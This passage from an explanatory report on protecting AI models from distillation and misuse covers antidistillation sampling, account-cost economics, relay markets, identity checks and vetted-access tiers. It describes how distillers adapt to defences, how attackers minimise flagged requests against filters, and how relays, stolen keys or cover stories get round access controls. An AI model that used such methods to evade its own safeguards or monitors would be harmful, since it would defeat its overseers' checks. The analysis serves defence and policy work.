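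Calculating *Δ* directly would mean training the proxy on every possible token and testing it each time. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They work out once which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at a chosen task, such as school mathematics, and keep a second copy with that change. For each token, *Δ* is then

*Δ* = (log *q*′ − log *q*) / *ε*

where *q* is the token's probability in the original proxy, *q*′ its probability in the worsened copy, and *ε* the size of the change. If making the proxy worse also makes a token more likely, then training the proxy to produce that token will tend to make it worse. The provider has to run both copies for every token it generates. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) names this computing cost as a drawback and looks for a way to keep the reasoning fluent without it.

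In the original tests, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had about 3 billion each. On a set of school-level word problems, the teacher could still answer 70% correctly, while a student trained on its reasoning did worse than one that had never trained on the teacher. Harming the student as much by only making the teacher's output more random cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

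The method still makes answers much less accurate for ordinary users. According to Libon and colleagues, reducing the teacher's accuracy by about 20% reduces the student's by about 40%. If the teacher's accuracy started at 80%, a distiller could detect its loss by grading about 45 answers.

Later methods are meant to be less conspicuous or more thorough. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) takes the risk of detection into account and alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) changes the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. Students trained on the rewritten text scored about 10% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, close to what guessing would achieve.

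### A distiller who adapts

Researchers had tested nearly all of these methods against a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. Libon and colleagues repeated the tests of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 questions, but let the distiller adapt to the defence. They considered only settings at which the teacher still got at least 70% of the questions right.

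The altered texts often contained repeated passages, which the distiller could remove without sending another request. Removing them was enough to lift the student above its untrained level at every setting tested. Sending twice as many requests, and asking again when an answer was wrong, brought the student almost back to normal at the three weakest of the five settings. On a service that let customers supply the first word of the answer, the student gained about five percentage points more. DeepSeek's API has this feature, but Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models.

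Libon and colleagues justify giving the distiller twice as many requests by comparing it with ordinary users. A user who gets a wrong answer from a weakened service will ask again, so the defence itself raises the number of requests that a legitimate user needs, and the distiller received the same allowance. At the stronger settings, where users have to retry most, this was enough for an almost complete recovery. A provider that limited retries to prevent this would make the weakened service even worse for its customers.

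Distillers can also keep training after they have copied the answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens those that turn out correct. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Right after distillation, the students trained on altered text did worse than one trained on normal text. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with it, and did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and no provider could sell a service that had lost 86% of its performance. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be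 too much.

The student model in this test had only half a billion parameters and all the problems were mathematical, so the result may not apply to large models or to tasks without clear right answers. But AI companies routinely combine distillation with reinforcement learning, and a test that stops before reinforcement learning will make a defence look more effective than it is.

The same paper casts doubt on returning only a summary of a model's reasoning as a defense against distillation. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand such summaries into approximate reasoning, which didn't have to match the hidden original, and trained a student on the result. After reinforcement learning, this student improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning. To prevent this, a provider would have to leave useful steps out of its answers, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs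 those steps too.

The evidence so far suggests that distillers can still use data containing altered answers, but they have to check the answers, discard some and send more requests. The newer methods have not yet been tested against the adaptive distillers that overcame antidistillation sampling.

### Customers suspected by mistake

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that the agencies are advising companies to degrade service for users without proof of wrongdoing. When a company mistakes an ordinary customer for a distiller, that customer gets worse answers and has no way to know. A customer that tests models in bulk, or runs a large business on one, can look a lot like a distiller.

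Secrecy also hides the mistake from the provider. A legitimate user who receives a subtly worse answer sees no refusal to appeal, and the answer does not count towards the false block rate because the service refused nothing. A provider that alters answers should count each altered answer to a legitimate user as a false block. Otherwise, its reported false block rate will fall as it switches from refusing legitimate users to misleading them.

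The agencies' main reply is that a warning would defeat the purpose of altering responses. This is true for the first few hundred answers, but a distiller who tests the service will detect a substantial alteration even without a warning. The agencies' list also favours alterations that leave the answer correct, such as a different valid line of reasoning. These would affect most customers little, but they may affect distillers just as little, since correct reasoning is good training data whichever approach it uses. Shallower reasoning would hurt distillers more, but it would also hurt every customer who has a hard problem.

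Informing researchers and evaluators protects people the provider already knows, but not an unknown start-up with unusual traffic. A provider could also make a general announcement that it sometimes alters answers, without telling the affected users individually. The advisory has had much the same effect by making the practice public, and SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are being downgraded.

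Under the rules in its system card, Anthropic instead lets users know immediately when their requests trigger the classifier. A distiller can then move to another account, but gets either no answer or one from an older model. A customer who triggers the classifier by mistake gets the same treatment, and knows to complain or use another model.

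## What new accounts and failed attempts cost the attacker

The limits that Sun and colleagues proved assume that new accounts and further attempts are free for the attacker. A provider can change that by charging for them.

### One party under many names

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or do work for strangers. If a computer stores copies of a file with three strangers, the file should be lost only if three machines fail, but if one machine has posed as all three, a single failure is enough.

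Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate parties only by doing something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass for ten members. If the tests take place one after another, even a weak machine can pass any number of them by reusing its computing power. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, since an attacker who controls enough members can vouch for any number of false ones. Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority, a large network can't ensure that each identity belongs to a different party.

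An AI provider is the authority for its own accounts, so it can require checks that the strangers in Douceur's paper couldn't impose on each other. But it relies on phone companies, card issuers and governments for most of these checks. Any check that an attacker can pass by reusing the same item for one account after another has the same flaw as the puzzles. *Identity Amortization* (2026) makes this point about phone numbers and network addresses, and cites research that found the same phone numbers behind many abusive accounts. If a phone number costs $2 and works for ten accounts, it adds only 20 cents to the cost of each.

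### Why a price works where detection fails

Charging for accounts doesn't help the tourist office tell Anna, who is collecting all three numbers, from Chris, but it limits how often Anna can try. Sun and colleagues conclude from the limits of their own work that a defence needs either a reliable way to link identities or a real cost for new identities and further attempts.

Suppose the player uses the quiz story, which passes 30% of the time, and needs a new $5 account for every request. Getting all three numbers then takes ten requests on average, which cost $50. A player with only $20 can make four requests and has an 8% chance of getting all three. With $50 the chance is 62%, and with $100 it is 96%. Discovering the visit story would still cut the average cost to about $19, but each request spent looking for it also costs $5. If the prize is $40, a player who knows only the quiz story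 will lose money on average.

Chris also pays $5, but he needs only one account and can keep it for years. The price therefore hinders an attacker only if they need more accounts than an ordinary user does.

*Identity Amortization* cites Laurie and Clayton, who examined a proposal to make email senders solve a small computing puzzle for each message. They concluded that it wouldn't stop spam, because spammers could use hijacked computers, and a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders. In later schemes by Gupta and others, however, honest participants use far fewer resources than the attacker when an attack is large.

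### The cost of an answer

For an attacker who wants many answers, the price of an account matters less than how many answers it yields:

cost per answer = usage fee + identity cost / answers obtained before a ban

The table uses invented figures. The third row uses the earlier example of a provider that bans accounts every two weeks, by which time each account may have collected 14,000 answers.

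| Identity cost | Answers before a ban | Added cost per answer | Accounts for 13 million answers | Added cost for 13 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20 | 25 cents | 650,000 | $3.25 million |
| $5 | 500 | 1 cent | 26,000 | $130,000 |
| $5 | 14,000 | 0.04 cents | about 930 | about $4,600 |

xAI's *Pricing* lists Grok 4.7 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 2,000 would cost 1.4 cents. Spending an extra cent per answer on identities would add less than the usage fee itself, while spending an extra 25 cents would make each answer about 19 times as expensive.

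Having to pay $130,000 would probably deter a hobbyist or a university group from collecting 13 million answers, but it would hardly deter a company that spends millions on training a model. A large company might even pay $3.25 million if the answers saved it more than that in research or paid human work, though a start-up would probably look for cheaper data, such as answers from an open model. Finding enough accounts may be harder than paying for them, because an attacker who can buy 26,000 accounts may not find sellers for 650,000.

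Neither sum applies to an attacker who wants forbidden help with just one task. If the task takes eight answers, one $5 account may be enough, and even a new account for each answer would cost only $40 in total.

Published figures suggest that the invented ones are within a realistic range. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column, gives two of Anthropic's counts. In the first, about 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. In the second, 5,380 accounts made some 300,000 exchanges in ten days, or about 56 each. At $5 an account, the added cost per answer would be 0.7 cents in the first case and 9 cents in the second. These are rough estimates, since an account may have kept working after the count ended. The columnist also discloses a business tie to MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses.

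A provider can charge for failures as well as for accounts. xAI charges $0.05 for a request to one of its APIs that its system stops before the model generates anything. If the service blocks a share *b* of an attacker's requests and charges *f* for each, every answer costs an extra

*f* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

At xAI's price, an attacker who fails half the time pays 5 cents per answer, but one who fails one time in ten pays only about half a cent. An ordinary user with a false block rate of 0.5% pays a fortieth of a cent.

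Failures can also raise the identity cost by bringing a ban closer. Suppose a service closes an account after seven refusals. On average, an attacker who fails one time in ten gets 63 answers from each account, and one who fails one time in a hundred gets 693. If each account costs $5, the lower failure rate reduces the account cost per answer from about 8 cents to less than 1 cent.

### Attacks that economise on failures

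Most research on attacks counts every request equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this misstates the cost, because a request that a filter flags can cost the attacker an account while an innocent one costs almost nothing. They proposed minimising

total requests × basic cost + flagged requests × cost of a flag

In the existing attacks on image classifiers that they measured, the classifier flagged at least half of all requests.

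Part of the reason is how these attacks search. Suppose there are 1,000 steps between an innocent picture and a forbidden one, and the attacker wants to find the step where the filter starts flagging. Halving the range each time takes about ten requests, of which the filter flags about half. An attacker who starts from the innocent end and moves one step at a time may need hundreds of requests, but the filter flags only the last. A compromise is to move in jumps of about 32 steps until the first flag, then go through the last jump step by step. This takes at most about 64 requests and two flags. The title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, in which somebody has to find the highest floor from which a dropped egg survives, while breaking few eggs.

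The new attacks reduced the number of flagged requests by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, the original attack needed 225 requests, 172 of which were flagged, while the adapted one needed 311, with 79 flagged. Using Meta's rule that seven violations bring a one-day restriction, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. At a hypothetical price of $5 per account, that would cost $60 instead of $125, or less if the attacker waited a day and reused the accounts.

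Avoiding flags sometimes takes too many extra requests to be worthwhile. For attacks that measure the size of a change by adding up small differences over the whole picture, it took 350 to 1,420 times as many requests in total. That makes sense only if a flag costs the attacker about a thousand times as much as an ordinary request. Debenedetti and colleagues made an educated guess, based on Facebook's and Twitter's rules, that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000.

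They also left out stateful monitors. Chen and colleagues built their monitors to detect long sequences of nearly identical images, so an attacker who avoids flags may become easier for these monitors to detect. The search is also harder to apply to language models, because there is no obvious series of small steps from an innocent sentence to a forbidden one. Severity ratings might provide a rough substitute.

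### What relays charge

The resale market gives some evidence of what access costs. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers that advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants are in this business, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

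Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that a study by the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later grew to more than 80,000. The article's summary uses the first count and its headline uses the second. Both are counts of servers running relay software, not of accounts, customers or businesses, and one business can run many servers. The increase doesn't show that the market grew eightfold, because the larger count may reflect a longer search, and some of the servers may have closed in the meantime.

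The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no network hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down most of the trade. The researchers saw how much data passed through some relays but couldn't read it, so they couldn't tell which customers were distilling and which were writing ordinary code.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reported in May 2026 that relays typically sold a dollar's worth of Claude tokens for about 1 yuan, or 14 cents. SOCRadar, a security company, lists a relay that advertises 500 calls to Claude Sonnet for 29 yuan, or about 0.8 cents per call. If the seller paid $5 for each account and nothing for usage, it would have to sell about 600 calls per account to recover the $5.

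Relays have ways to keep prices low besides cheap identities, so their low prices don't show that identities cost almost nothing. Some share one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Others use the free credit that providers give to new users. If a provider gives away $5 of usage with each account, that offsets part of what the attacker pays for an identity. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards. Relays may also sell records of their customers' conversations, or answer with a cheaper model than the one advertised. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one.

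Relays matter most to small attackers. Someone who wants eight answers doesn't have to buy an account, because a relay has a pool of accounts and sells access by the call. At 29 yuan for 500 calls, eight would cost about 7 cents if the relay sold them singly. The relay may also spread the calls over several accounts, which hides the connection between the calls. Bans cause little delay because specialised sellers replace a blocked account within 24 hours, according to 안.

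### Comparing the checks

A provider can make identities or failures more expensive in several ways, and each one also costs legitimate users something.

| Check | Cost to an attacker | Cost to a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | More accounts in use at the same time | Delays for heavy users |
| Deposit, lost after a ban | The deposit, for every ban | Money tied up, and lost after a mistaken ban |
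| Identity document | The price of a real person's identity or a good forgery | Privacy, and access for people without the right document |
| Payment check | A valid card for each account or group of accounts | Access for people without a card |
| Charge for blocked requests | A fee for each failure | The same fee for each false block |
| Privacy-preserving credential | The price of buying or renting one | Enrolment, and no second chance after a mistaken ban |

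Rate limits force an attacker in a hurry to buy more accounts. With a cap of 100 answers a day per account, an attacker who wants 13 million answers in 90 days needs at least 1,445 accounts at once, even if the provider bans none of them. The cap would also hold back a new company with a popular product. Providers can reduce this harm by raising the limit for established customers, as xAI does with its account tiers.

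Deposits are attractive because honest users get their money back. A $50 deposit, lost after a ban, would add $2.50 per answer for an attacker banned after 20 answers, and 10 cents for one banned after 500. If the provider wrongly bans one honest user in 100, honest users lose an average of 50 cents, but each person wrongly banned loses the full $50. Many students and users in poor countries couldn't afford the deposit at all. The provider would also profit from its own mistakes unless it gave the money to someone else. Charges for blocked requests have the same problem. Under xAI's fee, a security researcher with 100 wrongly refused requests would pay $5 and get no answers to them.

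Most customers notice payment checks less, because they pay by card anyway. Payment checks can also link accounts if the provider limits how many can use the same card. An attacker who uses a stolen card avoids both the charge and the link to their other accounts, and the card's owner pays instead.

Besides raising the price, identity documents can link an attacker's accounts. If Anna has to use the same passport for all three accounts, the service can tell that the requests all come from her, which is the information the monitors lacked. This works only if the person who shows the passport also gets the answers. Relays break that connection by using other people's identities. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks, and mentions an earlier black market where iris scans sold for less than $30 each. If a verified account also cost $30, it would add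 6 cents per answer if the provider banned it after 500 answers, and $1.50 if the provider banned it after 20. Even a strict identity check therefore has little effect on distillers if the provider is slow to ban them.

Such a check is a considerable burden on ordinary users. Anthropic accepts only a physical government document with a photo. It rejects digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents, so people who have nothing else can fail the check without having done anything wrong. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* offers no exceptions to the company's process. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that the selfie also produces a template of the user's face, which counts as biometric data. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic promises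 not to train models on the images, but if they leak, users can't change their faces as they could a password.

A privacy-preserving credential could avoid much of this. An issuer would check once that somebody is a real person who has no credential yet. That person could then use cryptography to prove this to an AI provider under a pseudonym, without letting the issuer see where they used the credential. Because each person would have only one pseudonym per provider, a ban would be hard to escape. A mistaken ban would therefore be much more serious, and the provider would need a reliable appeals process. The system also wouldn't stop people from selling or renting out their credentials, as the trade in iris scans shows.

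Most of these checks happen only once, when a user opens an account, so a relay can keep collecting outputs through the account without repeating them. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) proposes requiring each identity to complete a fresh computation by a common deadline in every period it stays active. The attacker can't combine the work for several identities. In tests, one processor core could keep one identity active per period, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to sign a message. However, a company that trains AI models has plenty of processors. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) instead uses tasks that need a person. If one person can do five tasks in the time allowed, 1,000 accounts need 200 people. Honest users would also have to do the tasks, and a relay could hire people to do them, as spammers have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs.

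Stricter checks also affect people who never use the model. Qian warns that whoever buys a recruit's face and documents to open a Claude account can reuse them for loans or bank fraud, and that the recruit may get the blame. This harm grows with the demand for verified identities, and a provider that considers only its own customers' inconvenience will overlook it.

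## Models offered only to vetted users

Creating new accounts doesn't help an attacker if only vetted users can reach the model. Suppose the tourist office lets only licensed guides use its assistant. The treasure hunter can no longer try one story after another and count the refusals, because outsiders get no replies. The treasure hunter now has to steal a guide's password, persuade a guide to ask, or get a guide's licence.

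Anyone can send requests to a filter and learn from the results, but applicants for vetted access get few decisions to learn from. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page on the company's scheme for security professionals, gives a target of two days for decisions on the lowest tier and says rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. At that pace, an applicant would get about 40 decisions a year, and the attacker who needed at least 22 replies to find one configuration among 1,024 would take more than six months. Applying under several names would be faster, but each name needs its own documents. OpenAI does not tell rejected individuals anything about the checks behind its decision. However, both companies publish what applicants must provide, so an attacker can prepare before applying.

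### Withheld models and their public versions

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The partnership, *Project Glasswing*, was meant to give defenders of important software a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June.

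A week later, Anthropic gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted customers get it with fewer safeguards.

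An attacker who wants Mythos's abilities can therefore skip the vetting and try to get past Fable's safeguards, using an ordinary account and all the feedback it provides. Vetting fully cuts off this feedback only while a model has no public version, as with Mythos Preview in its first two months.

Anthropic may again be limiting new models to vetted users. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If vetted customers receive a new model during the pause, outsiders will have no filtered version to practise attacking.

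OpenAI trains some models specially for vetted users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models completed requests for advanced attack techniques in an internal test:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
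| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme, removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses almost all of these requests. An attacker making such requests would gain little from a stolen Blue account but a lot from a stolen Red one. The test covers only the riskiest kinds of request, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

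### Who qualifies, and for what

Both companies now run tiered programmes for security work, some of which involves exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
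| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing team, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, a review in collaboration with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
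| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Identity or organisation checks, a suitable use; a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned work | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | A verified security setup | OpenAI's newest cyber model |

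Anthropic asks for more evidence for Red Team Access than for Defense Access. A penetration testing company can qualify by showing a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Organisations also attest to their own security measures, such as running background checks.

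Approval covers internal work only. OpenAI prohibits Daybreak customers from reselling access or sharing it with outsiders, which rules out the relays that sell ordinary accounts. Anthropic lets a security firm use Claude for clients after a separate approval, if staff review the results and clients never send requests to the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some customers with an existing exemption may use the programme with no retention. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak customers, and approval doesn't exempt them from data retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, a customer with a zero-retention agreement has to set up a separate safety process. An exemption protects a company's secrets but leaves less evidence if an employee misuses the model.

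The biology programmes are less developed. As of August 2026, Fable 5 passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

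OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers several factors, including their biosafety and security controls. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limit customers to the research in their approved application, such as vaccine development or genomics. Customers must also keep the application accurate, and failing to do so is a material breach of contract.

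### Getting in through someone else

Hardware keys and similar measures protect against stolen passwords, but not against stolen API keys, which a program can use without signing in. Anthropic's Defense Access allows API keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. A key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average, which may be enough for one dangerous task but hardly for copying a model. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key doesn't work from other addresses.

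None of this stops an employee with legitimate access from misusing it or lending it to someone else. The risk grows with the number of users. If each user has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing or lending their access in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 2.5% for a team of 25 and 7.2% for a team of 75. If all 200 or so Glasswing organisations had 25 users each, it would be over 99%. The 0.1% is only illustrative, but a programme with thousands of users needs very reliable people or a way to detect misuse. Anthropic's caps on users limit the risk from each organisation, but the total risk still rises with every organisation it approves.

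Giving contractors and partners access increases the number of computers that can reach the model. Unauthorised users reportedly accessed Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The model had no public version, so they must have used the systems or credentials of someone with access. OpenAI and Anthropic have since widened access to their models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security firms that build its cyber models into their own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced similar plans for partners' tools. A tool that returns only a finished report exposes much less of the model than one that accepts free text, but a break-in at the partner could expose the tool's connection to the model.

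An attacker can also apply openly, with a plausible cover story. Anthropic's evidence rules make this slow and expensive for the higher tiers, since even a small firm must have existed for a year and have two qualified testers. That would stop most criminals working alone, but probably not an intelligence service. The lowest tier requires much less.

Anthropic has confirmed that researchers it suspected of possible bioweapon work hid their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Nothing suggests that they belonged to a vetting programme. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A provider that approves such a platform still has to find out who is behind each request.

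Vetting can also fail by accident. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its identity checks, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. The users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Even if all of them were honest, one fault had affected decisions about many people.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) recommends combining vetting with monitoring, as banks do against money laundering. Monitoring can detect a customer who gradually turns to misuse, which identity checks alone can't do, but the checks are still needed to establish who is responsible. The proposal relies on research institutions to vouch for their scientists, because the institutions already vet them through hiring, training and biosafety reviews.

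If each guide's licence were tied to a single account, the tourist office could see that Anna had asked for all three numbers, just as it could with a passport check. She could get two other guides to ask for her, but they would have to risk their licences.

### How long a restriction helps

An attacker who can't get a withheld model may use a weaker one or combine several models. The best substitutes are open-weight models, because the attacker can run them without a provider seeing the requests. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that these models trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six.

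The estimates differ partly because Raschka used general benchmark scores and Epoch looked only at cybersecurity. Epoch's estimate is the better guide here. If its lag also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was a large advance, so open-weight models may take longer than usual to match it. In June, Anthropic estimated that such capabilities could become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

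Newer public models also catch up with those offered only to vetted users. On a test of rediscovering known security flaws, the vetted-only Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which is generally available with safeguards, scored 81.3% when those safeguards were switched off. Keeping Mythos 5.1 from the public therefore achieves little unless the safeguards on Opus 5.5 hold.

The months gained are useful only if defenders repair software in the meantime. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 73% are left after three months and 48% after seven. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but defenders must then repair each flaw, and users must install the repair. A dangerous biological technique may have no comparable repair, so a delay mainly postpones the risk while other protections develop.

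### The case for tiers

Tiers of access let a provider keep most uses open while restricting the few that could do great harm. Toh and Jain propose a general rule that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and possible consequences increase. Their first tier, for learning, allows anonymous use and downloadable weights. The second, for research and development, has identity checks that tighten as capability rises. In the third, only vetted organisations get access to frontier systems, and the provider records every use.

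Four ratings decide the tier: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). The system goes into the highest tier that any rating indicates:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A developer can't get a powerful model into the first tier by calling it a teaching aid. But one mistaken rating is enough to restrict a harmless system. If each rating were independently too high for 5% of the systems that belong in the first tier, the rule would place about 19% of them too high.

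The scheme also does not fully match current practice, because it classifies systems, while companies increasingly base access on who the user is. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying capability, which would put both in the third tier, yet anyone can use Fable. Anthropic in effect treats Fable's safeguards as part of the system. That is reasonable if the safeguards withstand adaptive attackers, but if they do not, the public already has access to a third-tier model.

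OpenAI originally favoured wide access for verified users. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with Anthropic's narrower approach. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's argument against reserving advanced models for a small group of approved organisations.

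Five months later, OpenAI did much the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the company's first "Critical" rating for cyber capability, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards on 3 September, but reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. The company planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue customers, but in late November they still had Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval. Meanwhile, Anthropic had opened its lowest tier, including Mythos models, to individual researchers.

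### Defenders left outside

Vetting can exclude the people it is supposed to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have found that the leading models often refuse their requests. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Independent researchers can't apply for OpenAI's or Anthropic's higher tiers, however skilled they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a hardware key. Anthropic says high demand is making its Red Team Access reviews take longer than the two-week target.

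Subsidies solve part of this problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical help, which may let a small hospital afford the tools. But a two-person laboratory without a service agreement or a biosafety office may still not qualify for the biology programmes, because they rely on institutions to vouch for people.

### Providers as gatekeepers

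The company that sells the model also decides who may buy it, so it may approve a big customer too easily or turn away a competitor. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and declined to name the first organisations with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access, but outsiders can't check how it decides.

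Existing safety policies offer limited reassurance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies left major decisions to the company's judgement, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed written commitments about catastrophic risk, so it is only indirect evidence about how fairly a company treats applicants.

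Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access. They accept that restricting frontier models still concentrates capability in fewer hands. Government involvement can also disrupt customers' access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

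### Purpose and permission

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access depends on stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. A passport or business register can help establish the user's identity, and the target may be visible in the request. Authorisation depends on an agreement between the tester and the system's owner, which the model normally can't see.

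In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asks for a test of an exploit against a named live server. GPT-5.5 with the lower level of trusted access offers a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack. The difficulty is that a hired tester and an attacker using a tester's account would make the same request.

Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A dishonest team can lie about this. Providers could require the system's owner to approve each target directly, which would catch some false claims but slow urgent work. This would be harder in biology, where the target is often a molecule or a virus with no owner to ask.

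## The campaigns to copy Claude and GPT models

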